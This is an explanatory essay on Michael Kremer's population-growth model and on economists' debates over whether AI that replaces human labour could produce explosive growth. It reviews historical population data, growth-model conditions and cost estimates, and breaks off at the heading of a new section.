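# Kremer's population model and explosive growth from AI: the reviews and the objections

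## How did a model of ancient population growth become an argument about AI?

Output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year since about 1870. But over thousands of years, world population and output grew almost imperceptibly at first, and then faster and faster. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that machines able to do human work would restart this loop at a much higher speed and cause explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of at least 30% a year. At that rate, about ten times today's 3% or so, the world economy would double in under three years instead of more than twenty.

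### Kremer's model

Kremer's simple model has three assumptions. The first is that output *Y* depends on technology *A*, population *p* and land *T*:

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to extra workers. The amount of land is fixed, so Kremer set *T* to 1. Because α is less than 1, twice as many workers on the same land grow less than twice as much food, so income per person, y = A · p^(α−1), falls as population rises.

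The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income is above some subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple version this happens instantly, so income always sits at ȳ, and the population that a given technology can support is

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer. If land's share, 1−α, is one third, which Kremer thought was generous, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

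The third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Ideas are also nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another from using it. So twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. If *g* is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate g · p.

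The result takes one more line. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and technology grows at the rate g · p, so

growth rate of population = g · p / (1−α)

In Kremer's model, the population growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. This claim applies to the whole world, or to a region isolated from the rest of it, but not to countries that trade and exchange ideas. Kremer observed that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that other people invented.

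Suppose a population of 100 million is growing at 0.05% a year (these are round numbers for illustration, not historical estimates). Under Kremer's rule, the population first doubles after 1,000 years. Its growth rate has also doubled by then, so the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250. The doubling times keep halving, so the population would become infinite after 2,000 years. If growth stayed at 0.05%, the population would double every 1,386 years.

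| Years elapsed | Population under Kremer's rule | Growth rate under Kremer's rule | Population at a constant 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 0.05% | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 200 million | 0.1% | 165 million |
| 1,500 | 400 million | 0.2% | 212 million |
| 1,750 | 800 million | 0.4% | 240 million |
| 1,875 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 255 million |
| 2,000 | infinite | infinite | 272 million |

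The right-hand column shows exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays the same. The left-hand column shows hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with the size of the thing growing, and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the general case as a growth rate of s · y^B, where *y* is the size of the population or economy and *s* is a constant. When *B* is zero, growth is exponential. When *B* is above zero, however slightly, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In Kremer's simple model, *B* is one.

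Kremer was not the first to fit such a curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when it would reach infinity. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Their equation had no economics behind it. Kremer supplied the economics, building on an earlier model by Ronald Lee, and found that the rule roughly matched estimates of world population until recent decades.

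### Why the loop broke

The doomsday date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the 1960 equation gave fairly accurate population totals into the 1980s and began to lose accuracy only around 1993. The growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved, according to a plain-language account of Roodman's work from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making foundation where he then worked.

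People then stopped having more children as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates it to about 1880 in developed countries, where fertility began to fall while incomes kept rising. Poorer countries followed later, so world population kept accelerating into the 1960s.

Kremer's paper already contains this turn. In the fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to income. As inventors multiply, technology advances faster, until births can no longer keep pace and income gradually rises above subsistence. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children, so the model ends with population growth slowing while income continues to rise. In a footnote, Kremer remarks that without this transition the simple equation would produce an infinite population in finite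 time.

Davidson describes the break in terms of accumulable inputs, which are inputs to production that people can increase by investing output. Machines are accumulable because a factory owner can spend this year's revenue on more of them. Labour was in effect accumulable too, as long as more food led to more people. After the transition, more output made people richer and better educated but didn't increase their number, so it no longer produced additional researchers.

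Growth settled at a constant rate instead of collapsing. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that this happened because the number of researchers kept rising with the human population, which roughly offset the increasing research effort each further advance required. If so, income growth should slow over this century as population growth does.

A rival explanation is that the acceleration ended because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, and that smaller families mattered little. If so, extra researchers, human or AI, would achieve less than the old loop suggests. Davidson examined this with several growth models. They gave accelerating growth even at the observed fall in research productivity, as long as population still depended on output. Once that link was removed, the acceleration stopped even when research productivity fell much less. This favours the demographic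 explanation, but the basic structure of the models is itself disputed, and Davidson accepts that the cause remains uncertain.

### From people to AI workers

AI enters the argument as a substitute for population growth. Davidson asks the reader to imagine that Google announces robots that can do any job a human can do, for less money. Total labour would then be human labour plus AI labour, and firms could spend output on more AI labour, so labour would again grow with output. Some of the new workers would do research, their ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more workers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) had made the same point two years earlier in *1960*, describing AI as a way to turn money into researchers.

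The AI case differs from Kremer's model of farmers in two ways. First, a person can raise only so many children, so a human workforce could never grow by 30% a year, however much food there was. Davidson doubts that machines would face any such limit. Second, in Kremer's model the additional people eat the additional output, so nobody gets richer. If the number of humans stays roughly flat while machines multiply, output per human rises, regardless of who owns it.

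The link between long-run growth and AI is older than Davidson's report. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) described the past two million years as three eras of steady exponential growth: hunting, when output doubled about every 224,000 years; farming, about every 909 years; and industry, about every six years once the transition to it is complete. Each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that after another such jump, output would double roughly every two weeks. Hanson's possible cause was computers, which some forecasts said would replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the raw computing power of a brain, in the mid-2020s.

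A couple of past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the predicted date of the next one depends heavily on the method. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the two eras before it, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2067 or 2075 by counting differently.

Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve, now for world output instead of population, and allowed for random shocks. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally. One reading was that output might still rise enormously, with AI the most plausible cause, although the equation does not include AI. Another was that growth might destroy some resource it depends on and the whole system might shrink.

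Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, put the argument about AI at the centre of his report. Open Philanthropy's staff had been forecasting when AI might speed up world growth about tenfold, and wanted to know whether economics gave them good reason to dismiss the idea. Davidson concluded that it did not. In the report's main text, he put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He got this figure by multiplying a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does.

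An appendix gives a higher figure, a tentative best guess of about 30%. It starts from a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", an AI able to do any task that a top-quality human could do remotely. Given such AI, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at about 60%, based on an 80% chance that the AI has a strong tendency to produce explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Without such AI, Davidson gives explosive growth only a 2% chance and thinks growth will most likely slow down. Davidson calls these numbers rough and says the overall probability might have been 15% or 60% on another day. The 45% rests on forecasts from 2021 and earlier, before the present generation of AI systems, so the conditional 60% is now the more useful number to debate.

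Experts' forecasts were far from either figure in the most systematic survey of long-run growth that Davidson could find, from 2018. None of the experts gave even a 10% chance that growth per person would average above 6% a year until 2100. Their peers had nominated them, partly for their contributions to research on economic growth. As far as Davidson could tell, they did not specialise in long-run forecasting, and on average they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The organisers showed them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention advanced AI, so it is hard to know what the experts would have thought of the argument.

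### The trend argument and the mechanism argument

Writers on this subject often run together two arguments that need different evidence.

The trend argument extrapolates from the past: growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years, so it will probably speed up again. This requires ancient data good enough to show a continuing acceleration, and a reason for a pattern that lapsed more than a century ago to resume. Roodman's 2047 and Hanson's two-week doubling time both come from this kind of extrapolation.

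The mechanism argument is about how production and research work, and it doesn't depend on ancient history. If machines can do what workers do, then output can buy more workers, and if the returns to adding workers, machines and ideas together are strong enough, growth accelerates. If historians established that growth was flat until 1750 and then jumped once, the trend argument would lose most of its force, but the mechanism argument would be unaffected. Conversely, even if ancient growth followed a perfect hyperbola, AI could fail to repeat it because one essential job could not be automated.

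The slowdown after 1880 is a serious problem for the trend argument. It fits the mechanism argument, which implies acceleration only while more output leads to more labour, so growth should slow once that link is broken. Davidson counts the timing as confirmation, but it seems fairly weak confirmation, given how much else about rich economies was changing in the same decades.

Davidson's report uses both arguments, and it also uses history as evidence for the mechanism. Growth accelerated when labour was last accumulable, before 1880, so by default we should expect it to accelerate again if labour becomes accumulable again. The 80% in the appendix depends partly on how well theories based on ideas explain the distant past. If that explanation is wrong, the 80% should come down, though not to zero, because Davidson also draws the same conclusion from standard economic models. Economists designed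 these models to describe the steady growth of the last century, but many of them also produce explosive growth once machines can replace labour in them. The report's remaining argument is a more modest version of the trend argument. Growth has risen before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be overconfident to rule out another rise.

Newer work uses only the mechanism. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors, where advances in one make research in the others more productive and higher output funds further research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors sends growth to infinity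 within six years.

Reviewers of these arguments range from doubtful to fairly favourable. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts the history. According to Davidson, he argues that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution, and proposes that growth rose in one slow step instead of accelerating continuously. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect AI to speed up growth, but gradually. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch, whose *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds on Davidson's analysis, think explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. The economists Trammell and Korinek survey the theory and give conditions instead of probabilities. They find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research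 alone might not.

The people in this debate are a small, connected group. Garfinkel commented on drafts by both Roodman and Davidson, Open Philanthropy funded Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and Korinek reviewed Davidson's report before co-authoring the 2026 paper.

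## Did growth before industrialisation follow a hyperbolic trend?

Everyone in this debate agrees that the world economy grew much faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BC, but they disagree about how growth changed in between. If Kremer is right, growth sped up more or less continuously as population rose, and the Industrial Revolution continued that long acceleration. On the rival view, growth stayed low for thousands of years with no clear upward trend, and then a one-off change raised it. Choosing between these views requires knowing how fast population grew before about 1700, the period for which the evidence is worst.

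### Kremer's two tests

Kremer began with estimates of world population at 38 dates between one million BC and 1990. For each of the 37 intervals, he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start. The points should lie on a straight line through zero if the growth rate is proportional to population, and on a flat line if technology advances at a rate that doesn't depend on population.

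In Kremer's fitted line, each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth. The line passed almost exactly through zero and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Giving long intervals more weight cut that share to 62% but barely changed the slope. Kremer also estimated the exponent, the *B* of Roodman's general formula, from the data and got values between 0.9 and 1.4, which he advised treating with caution.

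His other test doesn't need a time series at all. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If all four regions started with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more people, so they should have invented more by the time Europeans restored contact. Kremer's figures for about 1500 are these:

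| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to population, the four regions that remained inhabited would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

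The comparison between landmasses is suggestive, but it has only four data points, and big landmasses differ from small ones in other ways, such as having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the ranking of population densities better than their sizes. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's density, it implied 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. The comparison is also evidence about whether more people produce more technology, not about whether world growth rose steadily. Growth could have come in a few bursts even if population mattered a great deal. The case for a continuous trend therefore depends on the regression, which can't be more reliable than the population figures it uses.

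### Where the figures come from

Nearly all of Kremer's figures between 10,000 BC and 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For earlier dates he used a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Kremer wrote that the estimates before 200 BC rest on archaeological and anthropological evidence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the sources further back. As far as he could tell, the figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book decades older than Kremer's paper. Seven of Kremer's 38 dates fall in that span, which covers the whole period from the first farms to classical Greece.

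Deevey's numbers are no more reliable. Hanson dismissed them as "forty year old speculations from a single source" and used estimates from genetic studies instead. But a commenter on Garfinkel's post explained that genetic data reveal the "effective" population size, a technical measure of diversity that can fall while the actual number of people is rising, for instance when one tribe wipes out another and spreads over its land. Garfinkel had hoped to use genetic growth rates as a rough guide, but accepted that they probably weren't very informative about real populations.

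Switching to a different dataset doesn't help much, because the datasets are built from one another. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six of them and found that few, if any, were independent. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from the 1940s and, for the period before 10,000 BC, partly on the density of present-day gorillas. HYDE 3.2, a 2017 database that Newberry judges the best available, is essentially McEvedy and Jones with better figures for recent decades. Kremer's similar results from other series are therefore weaker support than they appear.

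The economic historian Timothy Guinnane gives the fullest criticism of the atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He shows how often McEvedy and Jones seem to have picked a round growth rate and calculated the population from it. Between AD 1 and 1000, population doubles in 35% of the 82 countries. Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. The series for Burma goes back to 400 BC, although the earliest evidence McEvedy and Jones mention is a count of houses in 1783. The atlas is wrong even for England, which has good records. It shows the population growing by 0.26% a year in the late seventeenth century, when the best reconstruction from births and deaths shows a slight decline. McEvedy and Jones were candid about these weaknesses, joking that they had "not often" pulled their figures out of the sky.

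Guinnane criticises economists who use the atlas to compare countries. He doesn't discuss Kremer, who mostly used world totals. Errors for single countries partly cancel in a world total, but not if McEvedy and Jones made the same guess everywhere. Guinnane also points out that they often inferred population from their view of how many people an economy could support, or from their idea of how population normally grows. This problem affects world totals too, so anyone who uses them to test a theory of growth is partly testing the compilers' assumptions.

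Kremer saw this danger but argued that random errors should hide his pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. He added that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, that would favour the theory he was trying to reject. His argument is reasonable in general, but it fails for one of the most important figures in the table.

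### How much depends on AD 1

That figure is the population in AD 1, which McEvedy and Jones put at 170 million. Guinnane points out that they defended it partly because it fitted their idea of a smoothly rising curve. A low figure for AD 1 reduces estimated growth before that date and increases it afterwards, so here the assumption of a smooth curve helps to produce an acceleration.

Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 425 million in 1500 and 545 million in 1600. Keeping those fixed and changing only AD 1 gives these annual growth rates:

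| Population in AD 1 | 10,000 BC to AD 1 | AD 1 to 1500 | AD 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.073% |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.048% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% | 0.037% |

With Kremer's figure, growth clearly speeds up. With a figure 1.5 times as high, it slows down if the later period ends in 1500 and speeds up slightly if it ends in 1600. For a period ending in 1500, growth stays constant if the figure is about 231 million, only 36% above Kremer's.

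Errors of that size are common in these estimates. Kremer's appendix lists three rival figures: 133 million from Deevey, 256 million (for AD 14) from Colin Clark, and 300 million as the midpoint of John Durand's range. According to the 2015 Book and Sword blog post *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, serious estimates for the Roman Empire alone under Augustus differ by a factor of three. The starting figure is uncertain too. Kremer mentions that some people put the population in 10,000 BC at 10 million. Combined with 255 million in AD 1, that gives annual growth of 0.032% up to AD 1 and 0.034% from then to 1500, which is almost no acceleration.

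The choice of end date also matters, because data that stop in 1600 include a century of fast growth after Columbus, when maize and potatoes from the Americas were beginning to spread through the Old World. Someone who believes in a continuous trend will count that century as part of it, while someone who believes in a one-off change can count it as the start of that change or as an accident of geography.

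### Testing the pre-industrial centuries alone

Kremer's line fit so well despite the poor early figures mostly because of the modern ones. In his table, population growth never exceeds 0.25% a year before 1700 but reaches 2% in the twentieth century. On a graph, the pre-industrial points cluster near zero, and the recent points determine the slope.

Deevey's series has population rising from 5 million in 8000 BC to 86.5 million in 4000 BC, when McEvedy and Jones have 7 million, and then to only 133 million by AD 1. Growth therefore falls from 0.070% to 0.011% a year, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Yet when Kremer ran his regression on Deevey's ten intervals, the slope was again 0.52 and the fit was even better, at 98%. Since the regression gives the same slope for two such different prehistories, it can't reveal much about prehistory.

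Kremer checked shorter samples. When long intervals are weighted more heavily, the link between population and growth is statistically significant in every sample that runs from one million BC to some date after 4000 BC. Without the weights, the link loses significance when the sample is extended to the decline of Rome, regains it, and loses it again when the sample reaches the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

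Garfinkel started in 10,000 BC instead and estimated the exponent from the data. Using data up to 1700, his range for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of one but includes zero, which means exponential growth. Weighting by interval length moved the exponent above zero, but nearly all of this shift came from a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, the exponent wasn't clearly positive until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel had little confidence in any of these results because he didn't trust the data.

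Roodman replied that Garfinkel should have tested whether the exponent is above zero, which is what matters for the future, rather than whether it is exactly one. Roodman's own estimate, for world output since 10,000 BC, is about 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism and agreed that his review had blurred the two claims. A range from −0.2 to 0.5 is fairly strong evidence against strict proportionality but hardly any evidence against a gentler acceleration. Roodman's estimate, however, comes from data that include the industrial era, and any series in which growth rises once and stays high will tend to produce a positive exponent, even if growth was steady before and after the rise.

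Roodman also thought Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's regressions too quickly. A bad model's errors usually follow a pattern, such as estimates that are too low for decades on end, and Kremer had at least checked for such patterns. This is a fair point, although the checks can't correct invented figures.

### A single transition, or several

Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition. On this view, some barrier to growth fell or some new feedback began in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast. He admits this is vaguer and less elegant than Kremer's theory. His reasons for taking it seriously come mainly from economic historians, most of whom give a similar account.

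In Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had cheap coal to run them. The machines led to systematic research and sustained growth, which then spread to other countries. Accounts like this explain why industrialisation began in Britain, which Kremer's theory struggles to do. China had perhaps thirty times as many people and comparable technology, but by most accounts it made almost no technical progress in the same period. Garfinkel also argues that growth had different sources before and after industrialisation. Before it, Chinese output grew for centuries largely through new crops and newly cleared land, and nearly all energy came from plants, animals and people, which limited what anyone could produce.

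A defender of Kremer can answer part of this objection by pointing out that his theory is about the whole world, or regions that had no contact with each other, so it doesn't predict which country should industrialise first. Roodman adds that economists already count institutions and culture as "technology", and that a larger population may try out more of those too.

Archaeology offers evidence that doesn't depend on the atlas. Researchers estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated bones, charcoal and other remains, assuming that more people leave more remains and correcting for the greater loss of older ones. Garfinkel looked at published population curves for several regions. Most show a short, steep rise, which the archaeologists tend to attribute to the start of intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or declines. Averaged over a few thousand years,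 growth in these periods was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. If this is right, the growth rate may not have trended upward between early farming and the Middle Ages. Roodman called this his favourite part of the review.

Still, this evidence is thin. Garfinkel read the curves off other people's graphs and did no statistical analysis. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the curves were almost useless for telling the two theories apart, and he expected a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz to supersede his own. Newberry thinks the archaeological record can support estimates for particular regions at particular times but is too patchy for world totals.

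The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the sharpest criticism in a long comment. He doubted that radiocarbon counts can track population at all when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, as they do when they take up farming. He also noticed that the supposed turning points fall at different dates in different regions, and suspected that people chose them after seeing the curve. In his experience, simulations of continuous but noisy acceleration produce curves that look much the same.

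Christiano agreed with Garfinkel about the figures for AD 1 to 1500 and was willing to discard them. But he thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without supporting the alternative he had in mind, Hanson's sequence of three exponential eras. Hanson's model has more parameters than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better whether or not it is true. But it fits badly after 1500, where the data are most reliable, because growth then rose over several centuries instead of jumping.

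Hanson's paper supports this. His eras fit the estimates of world output with an average error of under 2%, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola. Simply adding three exponentials together gave a visibly worse fit than his eras did. To get below 2%, he needed either a fourth era, with output doubling every 58 years from about 1730, for which he had no natural interpretation, or an extra parameter for each transition to control how gradual it was. In the second version, which he prefers, the industrial era doesn't become dominant until 2020.

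Garfinkel replied that there is no reason to expect a transition to look like the sum of two exponentials, particularly when it spreads unevenly across the world, and that population figures for 1500 to 1800 are still guesses in most places. This answers Christiano's objection to the phase transition, but it makes the idea harder to test. If the change can take three centuries and follow any path, it starts to look like continuous acceleration with irregularities. Christiano described how the two might be hard to tell apart. A small region that grows faster than the rest hardly affects the world total until it becomes large, and then world growth appears to jump.

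### What the record can and cannot distinguish

Population cannot have grown at a constant rate throughout history. No plausible error in the ancient figures would change this, since 4 million people growing at even 0.5% a year would have passed today's population in about 1,500 years. There is also fairly good evidence that growth sped up when farming began. Newberry cites archaeological signs of a rise in birth rates, as well as genetic work. The HYDE data fit this pattern, with almost no sustained growth among hunter-gatherers, around 0.1% a year among farmers and around 1% after industrialisation.

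The theories could be told apart by how growth behaved between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but the historical record is too poor to show whether it rose slowly or fluctuated around a low average. Even Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)", although Cold Takes uses the accelerating pattern to argue that this century may be the most important one. Garfinkel's claim that there is "very little empirical support" for the hyperbolic trend therefore seems right, but this lack of support is not evidence that the trend was absent.

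People fall back on their prior beliefs, which differ. Christiano prefers one noisy process to several special events. Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that one equation could describe foragers, rice farmers and factory owners. Roodman's results offer some support to each side. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820, and he concedes that the accelerations may well have come in episodes. But the model includes so much randomness that in reruns from 10,000 BC, by Garfinkel's recollection, growth took off before AD 1 about a quarter of the time. A theory that allows the Industrial Revolution to arrive two thousand years early is very hard to refute with a few dozen population estimates, so its agreement with them is only weak evidence for it.

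## Do growth models predict an explosion if AI replaces labour?

In the standard growth models, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how much output rises with more workers and machines, and how much technology improves with more research. Economists who model AI and growth need to know these two quantities, and mostly don't use ancient population figures.

### The condition

Write output as

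Y = A · K^d

*A* is technology, as in Kremer's model. *K* is all the inputs that can be accumulated, which would include AI workers if AI could replace people. When *K* rises by 1% and technology stays the same, output rises by *d*%. Land and other fixed factors keep *d* below 1.

Technology comes from research, and each advance makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

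*R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster technology advances when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For technology to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. Technology then grows *r* times as fast as research effort, where r = λ/β is the research returns ratio.

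Now suppose that output grows at a steady rate *g*, and that people always invest the same shares of it in research and in accumulable inputs. Research effort and *K* then grow at rate *g* too. Better technology adds r · g to the growth of output and the extra inputs add d · g, so output grows at

(r + d) · g

If r + d is 1, this equals *g* and growth stays steady. If r + d is greater than 1, output grows faster than inputs, which allows still more investment, and growth becomes hyperbolic. If r + d is less than 1, growth fades unless something else, such as a rising population, sustains it.

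Erdil and Besiroglu prove this in an appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Their derivation also gives the exponent in Roodman's formula, where the growth rate is s · Y^B:

B = (r + d − 1) / (d + 1/β)

Trammell and Korinek (2023) derive an equivalent condition in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and point out that Kremer's model has the same form, with people in place of machines. Kremer's simple version left out the fact that ideas get harder to find, so β was zero, *r* was infinite and growth accelerated whatever land's share was.

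### Putting numbers in

The usual estimate of *r* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For the US economy as a whole, the estimate is about 0.32, which means research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as technology.

If AI can do all the work, in laboratories as well as factories, the condition holds easily. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so *d* would be about 0.95 and r + d about 1.27. Growth would be hyperbolic even if *d* were 0.7.

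If AI took over production but people still did the research, the result would be milder. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if technology kept improving at a constant rate, the economy's growth rate would rise more than tenfold and then stay steady. By their formula, an economy whose output per person grows at 2% a year would reach about 27%, just short of explosive growth. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to contribute to research too. With *r* at 0.32, contributing about a sixth of research input would be enough.

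The condition is harder to meet in a farming economy, because land matters more. Land's share of output has to be below about a third. Kremer's illustrative figure was exactly one third, which makes r + d equal to 0.99, almost at the threshold. This may help explain Garfinkel's finding in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. Evidence from modern American laboratories may be a poor guide to how medieval farmers invented things, but if ideas got harder for those farmers to find at anything like the modern rate, the model does not necessarily predict hyperbolic growth.

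Automating research alone has a much smaller long-run effect. If production still needs people, extra machines add little without extra workers, so *d* is effectively zero and *r* itself must exceed 1. With *r* at one third, growth in output per person still depends on population growth. In the long run it equals *r* times population growth when people do the research. When machines do it, better technology also pays for more research, and the multiple becomes r/(1−r). Long-run growth therefore rises from one third of population growth to one half. If population grows at 1% a year, that is a change from 0.33% to 0.5%. (Actual growth has been faster because a rising share of people work in research, which can't continue indefinitely.)

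A burst of rapid progress could still come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst might produce the machines needed to automate production, and then the first case would apply.

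Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that growth will soon become explosive. With full automation, *d* at 0.95, and the generous assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1), *B* is about 0.21. Output then has to rise about 50,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. An economy following this curve from 3% growth a year would take about 140 years to reach 30%. A faster explosion requires growth to jump at the start, when people first become able to build workers.

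### What the survey of models found

Trammell and Korinek first circulated their survey in 2023, revised it in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. These are its main results for long-run growth:

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No fixed factor | The growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| Production | Land has a small, constant share | Much higher but steady |
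| Research | *r* below 1 | Somewhat higher but steady |
| Research | *r* above 1 | Hyperbolic |
| Research | A hard limit on parallel work | Somewhat higher but steady |
| Research | Rivals quickly make each invention obsolete | May rise or fall |
| Both | r + d above 1 | Hyperbolic |

The first row describes machines that build more machines. Even without better technology, their number grows exponentially. If technology also improves, each machine builds more copies each year than it did the year before, so their number might double in the first year and triple in the second.

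Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, growth would still accelerate if people saved less as they became richer, though more slowly. The robots could also be expensive at first. As long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

The paper's abstract has become more definite since 2023. The 2023 version stated that letting capital "self-replicate" "typically speeds up growth". The current version states that fully automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate", and calls this result robust. The change is partly in scope, because the older sentence also covered partial automation.

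### Growth from AI workers alone

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two main arguments that AI would make growth explosive. The first is the condition above, which they usually approach by setting *d* to 1. Charles Jones explains the reasoning. To double production, a firm can build an identical factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers, without inventing the product again. Doubling all the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and any improvement in technology increases it further.

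Erdil and Besiroglu support this model partly with history. The model fits the acceleration that Kremer described and the lack of further acceleration once population growth slowed. It also fits the fact that long-run economic growth has never much exceeded the fastest rate at which human populations can grow. They acknowledge that the ancient data are disputed, but find the argument persuasive even if the model is wrong about the past. That seems reasonable, since their estimates of *r* and *d* come from modern economies. Without the history, though, there is no example of the whole loop operating.

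Their other argument needs no new ideas at all. Technology stays fixed, labour accounts for 70% of output and capital for 30%, and firms can buy AI workers as well as equipment. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is at most

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost from the price of Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023 and a guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. That gave $15,000 per worker, so a saving rate of 20% would have been enough, which is within the range of Western experience.

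These figures date from 2023 and were uncertain even then. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations as assumed, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, any rise in chip prices as demand grew, and wear and tear. If a chip or machine loses about 30% of its value each year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, which East Asian countries have reached but Western ones have not. The higher rate seems more realistic, because Erdil and Besiroglu's own cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. However, they expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would make the condition much easier to meet by the time suitable AI arrived.

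A deeper objection to growth without new ideas is that it may be hard to keep raising each person's consumption without inventing anything. Doubling both population and output leaves consumption per person unchanged, whereas AI workers would have to produce more for the same number of humans. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology, provided resources allowed it. They don't strongly endorse the calculation, and they accept that explosive growth would be considerably harder to achieve if AI could not speed up research.

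### Are research returns too low?

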